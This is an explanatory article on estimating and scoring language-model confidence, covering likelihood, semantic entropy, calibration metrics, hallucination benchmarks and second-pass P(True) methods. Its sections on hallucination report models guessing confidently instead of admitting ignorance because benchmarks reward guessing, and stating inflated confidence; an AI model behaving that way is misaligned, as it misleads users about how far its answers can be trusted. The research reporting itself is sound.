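# Verbalized confidence and self-reflection in language models: when a second inference step improves uncertainty estimates

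## What does it mean for a language model to be confident, and how is that scored?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train it on a very large body of text and then tune it to answer questions. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true, and researchers call a fluent, plausible statement that is false a hallucination. Because a hallucination reads just like a correct answer, people who rely on these models want each answer to come with a number that is high when the answer is probably right and low when it is probably wrong.

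There are several ways to get a confidence score from a language model. The one that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model computes while it writes. Another has the model write a confidence next to its answer. A third, which takes more computation, is a second pass, in which the model runs again once the answer is final and assesses that answer. Whether a second pass gives "better" confidence depends on which of at least two senses of the word researchers are using, since confidence can be better in one sense but not in another.

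### From tokens to a likelihood

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the question plus everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats. Every token in a finished answer therefore has a probability attached, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it in this way, with one factor for each token:

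$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, whose T tokens are numbered in order, and the upright bar means "given". The plain answer likelihood, p(y | x), is the product of the token probabilities. The length-normalized form is their geometric mean, p(y | x)^(1/T). In practice, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, so the product becomes a sum and the geometric mean becomes an ordinary average.

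Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and their geometric mean, the cube root of 0.36, is about 0.71. The model therefore looks unsure or fairly confident about the same answer, depending on which figure is used. The product is the chance that a fresh random draw would start with exactly these three tokens in this order, not the chance that the answer is true. The geometric mean is not the probability of any event, and *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) remarked that this averaging had worked in experiments but had little theory behind it.

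Confidence is simpler to define for multiple-choice questions. If the answer is a single letter, the confidence is the probability of that one token. If the options are phrases, the experimenter can score each option and rescale the scores so that they sum to 1. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) does this with both summed and averaged log-probabilities, and treats the results as two separate baselines because the two rules can favour different options.

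### How wording gets into the number

Each token probability in the product is at most 1, so a longer answer nearly always scores lower. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, even though the model is equally certain at each step.

Averaging over tokens tends to overcorrect for length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on translation, summarization and grade-school mathematics. Uncertainty computed from the whole-answer probability rose with length, while uncertainty computed from two per-token averages fell. In translation, output quality barely depended on length, so both trends were artefacts. In mathematics, harder problems need longer solutions, and the longer solutions were more often wrong, so some penalty for length is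 justified. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that length normalization made likelihood worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that length alone, with shorter counting as more confident, was a competitive signal. No single normalization suits every task. Kuhn and colleagues note that dividing by length assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes about right and sometimes not.

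Paraphrase causes a separate problem, because it splits the probability of one answer across several wordings. In an example from the same paper, a model answering "What is the capital of France?" gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The likelihood of the string "Paris" is 0.5, but the answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.9. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had described the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed amount of probability though only one of them is a listed option. A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), showed that this competition cannot change which option wins as long as the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even then, the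 raw likelihood is too low as a measure of confidence, by the amount of probability given to synonyms.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the leading closed reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, generally do not expose their token probabilities. Without those probabilities, outsiders cannot compute answer likelihood.

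### Three other signals

Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes out, as a number or in words such as "very likely". It is called same-response confidence when the model writes it in the same output as the answer, which requires only a few extra tokens.

A second pass is another inference call about an answer that is already final. The prompt may request a number or a true-or-false verdict, and it may first have the model look for faults in its reasoning.

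Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times, with random draws switched on, and looks at how far the answers vary. Sampling agreement is the share of the repeated answers that match the one under assessment, so seven matches out of ten give 0.7. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning and then measures the spread over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

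Here p(c | x) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. For the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings, with lower values meaning less uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a version that counts how many samples fall in each group, for models whose probabilities are unavailable. They acknowledge that the method catches only errors that change from one sample to the next. If training has left a model with a common misconception, ten samples may well all give the same wrong answer, and the method would miss the error.

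Any of these numbers can look like a probability without matching how often the model is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the share of sampled answers that had the most common meaning with how often that meaning was correct. For base models, which have had only the first stage of training, the two agreed closely when the models answered in a word or a sentence. Later tuning by reinforcement learning broke this agreement, and so did step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Most people use models with both, so confidence needs to be scored against results.

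### Scoring the probabilities

The usual scores use a confidence c between 0 and 1 for each answer and a label y that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 0.95 to each of its six right answers and 0.80 to each of its four wrong ones.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right:

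$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, then, 80% should be right. This is a property of a collection of answers, and it gives no guarantee about any one of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from it. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

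$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,acc(b) - conf(b)\,\bigr|$$

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall in two bins, which contribute 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| = 0.03 and 0.4 × |0 − 0.80| = 0.32, so its ECE is 0.35.

The choice of bins affects the ECE. If a single bin ran from 0.8 to 1.0, it would contain all ten of Model B's answers, with average confidence 0.89 and accuracy 0.6, and the ECE would drop to 0.29 though the model is the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the measure's main weaknesses, along with the fact that ECE can easily be pushed towards zero by attaching the overall accuracy to every answer, as Model A does. Some recent work, such as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), uses a smoothed version without bins, which addresses the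 first weakness but not the second.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.80² = 0.2575. Lower is better, so Model A's score is slightly better, which may seem odd because its confidence carries no information about individual answers.

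This happens because the Brier score combines calibration and resolution. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into these two terms and a third, uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy. Both models get six out of ten answers right, so their uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calibration term raises the score when stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. The resolution term lowers it when the model's confidence sorts answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the overall figure. Model A is calibrated but doesn't sort its answers, so both terms are zero and its score is 0.24. Model B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which gives it the largest possible resolution, 0.24, but its calibration penalty of 0.2575 brings its score to 0.2575, close to Model A's.

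### Scoring the ranking

AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and considers only their order. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$AUROC = P(c_{right} > c_{wrong}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{right} = c_{wrong})$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Model A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order doesn't change AUROC (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC for that reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale, and sampling agreement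 can take only a few values when there are few samples, so comparing the raw numbers would mostly reflect differences in scale.

The remaining score comes from the practice of declining to answer. A system sets a threshold and answers only when confidence reaches it. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a way to compare confidence scores for image classifiers, and language-model researchers have taken it over:

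$$AURC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

R_k is the error rate among the k answers with the highest confidence. For Model B, the first six terms are zero and the rest are 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. This gives an AURC of about 0.113, the lowest possible for any ordering of these ten answers.

Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its AURC depends on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the expected error rate is 0.4 at every coverage, and so is the expected AURC. If it keeps the answers in file order, the AURC could be anything from 0.11 to 0.74. Ties matter more for verbalized confidence than for likelihood, because models tend to write round numbers and many answers share the same one. AURC also depends on the model's base error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction in chemistry, points out. Two methods that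 score different sets of answers can therefore differ in AURC only because one set contains more errors.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.6 every time) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.40, ties broken at random |
| Model B (0.95 if right, 0.80 if wrong) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Better value | lower | lower | higher | lower |

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 for ranking right answers above wrong ones. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the published results they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. An improvement from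 0.70 to 0.80 is therefore worth having, but the system must still either withhold many right answers or let many wrong ones through.

Scoring confidence requires first deciding which answers are right. Free-form answers are often graded by a program that measures word overlap with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of grading across four datasets and four models. A common overlap measure favoured short answers, as does the likelihood product, and this shared bias made likelihood look better than it was. Under that kind of grading, answer length alone performed competitively as a confidence score, but it came last when another language model graded the answers. Model graders also agreed best with human annotators. However, if one model supplies both the grades and the confidence,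 its mistakes in the two can coincide and inflate the result. That is a reason to check who or what graded the answers in any study of second passes.

### Better numbers or a better order

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, state that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective answering. The two toy models illustrate both points. A user who trusts Model B's numbers and accepts everything at 0.8 or above accepts all ten answers, four of which are wrong. With a cut-off of 0.9, the same user accepts only the six correct answers. Model A's 0.6 matches its average accuracy, but no cut-off helps the user select its correct answers.

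Real methods can also do well on ECE and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. Temperature scaling, a standard repair, divides a model's raw scores by a constant to soften its confidence. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), it brought ECE down to competitive levels, but AUROC remained poor. The fitted constants were large, mostly between 5 and 10, and lowered confidence on all questions alike until it was near the average accuracy, which is a step towards Model A. Phalod found the reverse with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on difficult school science questions. Phalod replaced length-normalized likelihood with a second pass that asks whether the chosen answer is correct and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. For the same answers, this raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 but worsened ECE from 0.166 to 0.239. The Brier score improved slightly,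 from 0.268 to 0.238, because the gain in separation outweighed the loss in calibration.

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches accuracy. They also criticize the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for omitting calibration results. Yona and colleagues want hallucination evaluations to prioritize discrimination. Discrimination seems more important for catching false answers, mainly because poor calibration is easier to fix. With a modest set of graded answers, an engineer can learn that Model B is wrong when it reports 0.80 and right when it reports 0.95, and relabel those scores accordingly. Relabelling can't, however, separate right answers from wrong ones if they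 all have a score of 0.6. Calibration still matters when a person acts on a reported "90%" or a program weighs the number against the consequences of a mistake.

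## Which questions lead models to make things up, and how sure do they sound?

Semantic entropy misses errors that stay the same across samples. How much that matters depends on why a model gives a false answer. Sometimes the model lacks the fact and guesses, and sometimes it repeats a falsehood learned from its training text.

### Guesses and learned falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Some researchers call this confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines as answering without enough knowledge, so that repeated answers are arbitrary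 or contradict each other.

A falsehood learned in training is steadier than one the model makes up. Training text contains many errors, and a model trained to imitate it learns some of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asserting that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

Measures of uncertainty should therefore catch guesses much more easily than learned falsehoods. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a semantic entropy of 5.9, and two of its samples will almost never agree. A model that names Australia's capital as "Sydney" 95% of the time and "Canberra" 5% of the time has an entropy of only 0.2. A model with those probabilities reversed would have the same entropy but would nearly always be right. Sampling agreement and answer likelihood have the same weakness, since both would be high for "Sydney".

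These two kinds of error can overlap. A model that doesn't know where someone was born may guess from the person's name and make the same guess every time. Other errors involve neither a copied false belief nor a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3. The model processes text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

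### What the benchmarks draw out

TruthfulQA is the standard test for learned falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, each with right and wrong reference answers. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the tempting wrong answer is arthritis. The test's age is a problem because the questions have been public since 2021. Kalai and colleagues note that later tuning reduces common misconceptions, so a recent model could do well on TruthfulQA and still repeat less famous falsehoods.

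SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, mostly leads models to guess. It has 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A second model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Google researchers published a smaller, cleaned-up successor, SimpleQA Verified, in 2025.

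TriviaQA, from 2017, contains about 95,000 questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote. Many concern facts that appear often in training text, so a large model answers most of them correctly, and its remaining errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds. PopQA, from 2023, targets rare subjects. Its roughly 14,000 questions come from templates, such as ones asking for a person's occupation or place of birth, filled in from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question includes the number of Wikipedia page views for its subject, so researchers can see how errors increase as subjects become more obscure. Most errors on rare subjects should be guesses. However, occupations have a few very common answers, so a model that always guesses "politician" will look more certain than one that guesses a birthday.

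Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is a later version of the Kalai paper and was published in *Nature*. It reports each model's accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each error. The approximate shares of wrong and missing answers can be calculated from those two figures.

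| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers by far, but when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half of its own missed questions, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't measure.

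### A test on common misconceptions

Cho and colleagues compared several ways to detect learned falsehoods on TruthfulQA. They gave models the benchmark's right and wrong answers to read and recorded the internal state (the long list of numbers a model computes at each token) at the end of each answer. They then trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones and tested it on other questions.

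The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four models that were also tested with output-based measures. Semantic entropy reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on those models. On Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, the classifier scored 0.94 and semantic entropy scored 0.58. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" in a second pass, scored 0.44 to 0.64 across the four models and beat semantic entropy only on Qwen2-7B.

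The gap closed on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three sets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, about level with a detector that used the model's internal states. In the same comparison, it scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The main results give 0.64 for the same model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are far below the classifier's score. Cho and colleagues explain the contrast much as the prediction above would, saying that the model favours the wrong answer on a misconception and anything computed from its output reflects that.

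The poor result for semantic entropy is weaker evidence against the measure than it looks, because semantic entropy describes a question rather than a single answer. If each question contributes one right and one wrong answer and both receive the question's entropy, the AUROC must be 0.5, however well the measure picks out hard questions. The reported values are only slightly higher. Semantic entropy might do better on answers the models wrote themselves, which this experiment didn't use. P(True) scores each answer separately, so its poor result is stronger evidence against it.

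A classifier trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on the three ordinary sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. So part of what it learned must be specific to TruthfulQA, although answer length explains almost none of it (a classifier using only length reached 0.54). Training on several datasets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters.

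A further experiment suggests that the models use this internal signal to some extent. Qwen2-7B got 56% of a held-out set of TruthfulQA questions wrong. When Cho and colleagues shifted its internal state in the direction that the classifier associated with correct answers, the error rate fell to 52%. A shift in the opposite direction raised it to 61%, and random shifts changed it by less than a percentage point. So a model seems able to carry information about a falsehood that neither its answer nor its P(True) score reveals. Whether a better second pass could bring that information out is a separate question.

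### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training causes language models to guess and that grading then preserves this behavior. On the first point, they prove that a model will make errors after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate text, even if all the training text is true.

The proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

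$$err \ge 2\cdot err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model writes, err_iiv is its error rate on the recognition test ("is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. It concerns the probabilities the model gives to text, not whether the model is right 80% of the time when it writes "80%".

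Birthdays are a bad case because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. For facts like these, the paper derives a bound from the singleton rate sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

$$err \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The bound holds with at least 99% probability, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, if 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons (seen exactly once), the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is negligible. Singletons matter because, as Alan Turing showed, their share of a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. A pretrained model will often encounter birthdays that weren't in its training data, and it will supply dates for them about as often as the training text does.

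This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Later tuning could in principle push a model towards that behaviour, and the second half of the argument is about why tuning hasn't pushed models further in that direction.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right is a better strategy than admitting ignorance. The tenth gives at most a little credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini ranks lower on accuracy, with 16.0% right, but it got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer the rest. When both models were told always to guess,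 GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), so it had not been declining for lack of knowledge that o4-mini had.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

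which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues tried this on the four models in the table above. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. That is a fairly direct sign of overconfidence, as it depends on what the models did and not on any number they wrote.

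They also tried a safeguard: the model answers twice, then checks in a further call whether the two answers are consistent. If they aren't, the system answers "I don't know". This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading, but raised its score on the same responses from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to adopt the safeguard. Declining does lose some correct answers, and Yona and colleagues recommend comparing methods by how many useful answers each one keeps at a fixed error rate.

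*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published reply to the OpenAI account, argues that hallucination comes from the architecture. It says the account assumes that a model can represent facts and detect when one is missing, and that changing incentives can alter a model's behaviour without grounding it in fact. This seems too strong. The two small OpenAI models had about the same amount of knowledge, yet one made far fewer errors, so training can reduce hallucination without adding knowledge. The reply is more convincing about learned falsehoods, because even a large penalty for errors won't lead a model to decline a question when it is sure of a misconception.

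The theory also leaves open how much of the guessing comes from missing knowledge and how much from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment to separate the two by comparing requests about obscure but real things with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to help with either kind, but an honest response to each looks different.

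### How sure they sound

The SimpleQA results measure overconfidence by whether a model answers. Two studies from 2026 instead had models state their confidence as a number. The first, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. It had 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The model gave its answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in the same response.

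The study's baseline is a model that guesses among the four options and says 25% each time, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. A model that always states its own average accuracy a, like Model A in the previous section, gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.1875 if it is right a quarter of the time. The fourth column below gives a(1 − a) for each model.

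| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |
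| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its stated confidence still did better than a constant value would have done. Claude Sonnet 4 would have done slightly better by stating 58% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55%. Flash-Lite is recent, so newer models aren't always better, but within each family and generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score.

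The best models were underconfident instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to give 25% confidence although they guessed right more often than that. This is hard to reconcile with the negative scores on SimpleQA unless the type of question matters a good deal. A multiple-choice question about a kiosk in Madrid more obviously calls for admitting to a guess than an open question about an obscure general does. The benchmark is also small, one person wrote all the questions, and there was only one human volunteer. AI companies have released stronger models since.

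*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of older models, with an analysis plan registered in advance. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depends strongly on difficulty, which the average doesn't show. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it stated 79% and got 93% right. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence drops less than accuracy as questions get harder.

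Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by having the models predict the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also gave the probability that each prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and official life tables supplied the true probabilities. The average estimated probability of being within one year was 34%, compared with a true probability of 10%, while the estimate for 20 years was 81%, compared with a true 92%.

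The five reasoning models did much better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. Memory may explain part of this advantage, because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 often showed strong signs of having learned the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also better calibrated than any of the chat models, and they almost never showed strong signs, though about a third of Sonnet 4's responses showed weak ones.

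One of the six sets amounts to a second pass, because the model only had to state its confidence in a finished answer that the prompt presented as the model's own. About 52% of these answers were true, and the rest were deliberately false. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%, which is about right, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%.

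## How is a second confidence pass carried out?

Suppose a user asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers "James Monroe". The third president was Thomas Jefferson, so a useful second pass would give this answer a low score. Methods for the second pass differ in the text they give the model and in what the software reads from its output.

### The probability of "True"

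Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their example prompt repeats the question, gives "James Monroe" as the proposed answer, lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops where the letter should come. The software runs the model once over the prompt and reads its next-token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

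Phalod uses the words themselves instead of letters. This takes a little more bookkeeping, because a model's vocabulary usually has several versions of each word, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. For each token v, the model computes a raw score ℓ_v, known as a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(ℓ_v). If T is the set of "True" versions and F is the set of "False" versions, then

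$$\ell_{True} = \log\sum_{v \in T} e^{\ell_v}, \qquad \ell_{False} = \log\sum_{v \in F} e^{\ell_v}$$

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{True} - \ell_{False}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here that value equals the total probability of the "True" versions divided by the total probability of the "True" and "False" versions combined. Suppose that, after the Monroe prompt, three versions of "True" have probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, two versions of "False" have 0.15 and 0.05, and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.20. The totals are 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", so P(True) is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the model would be fairly confident in a wrong answer.

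Not all papers compute P(True) this way. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compare only the highest logit on each side, which would give 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 in the example. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) skips the division because the other tokens had negligible probability in its experiments. Skipping it would give 0.60 in the example.

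Some models don't start their reply with "true" or "false". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, has the model write out its reply. The software then searches backwards from the end for either word and reads the probabilities at that position.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, nearly all without any tuning after pretraining. The models answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, filled in the last word of a passage, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short programs. They then rated their own answers.

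Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This gap widened with model size, even though larger models also make subtler mistakes.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated in what the paper calls the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contained six handwritten examples but none from the task being tested. P(True) was typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, scored above 50%. The large model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well.

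Adding 20 graded examples from the same task improved calibration but had little effect on AUROC. This would be expected if the model mostly learned from the examples how often answers to such questions are right, since that would shift all its scores without showing which answers are wrong. The result also means that good calibration required graded answers from the same task.

Another version showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was right. In the paper's example, the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the question is whether "James Monroe" is right. Showing the samples improved the ratings considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on mathematics solutions and programs. Using both the 20 examples and the comparison samples gave the best Brier score on every task.

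Models had difficulty judging their own answers, and models of every size were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. When trained only on trivia, it scored 0.606 on the missing-word task, but training on four tasks, including that one, raised this to 0.853. This predictor isn't a second pass. It never receives an answer, so it can't score "James Monroe" and "Thomas Jefferson" differently.

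Later results on calibration are less encouraging. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that, on long answers to science questions, many models gave a P(True) near 1.0 whether or not the answer was right. Yeom and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets, and the average ECE on each set was between 0.27 and 0.37. Tuning after pretraining may be part of the reason. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models tuned on human feedback and found them badly calibrated on other tasks, though dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this.

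### Asking for a number

P(True) requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The alternative is to have the model write its confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) do this in a follow-up turn. After the model answers "James Monroe", for example, the next message asks for the probability that its answer is correct. If the model replies "90%", the software records 0.9.

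Self-probing means asking for the confidence number in a fresh session. The new prompt contains only the question and "James Monroe" as a possible answer. The model may not recognize the answer as its own in either session. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from text that someone else supplied. But the fresh session leaves out the model's earlier statement that Monroe was the third president, along with any reasons it gave.

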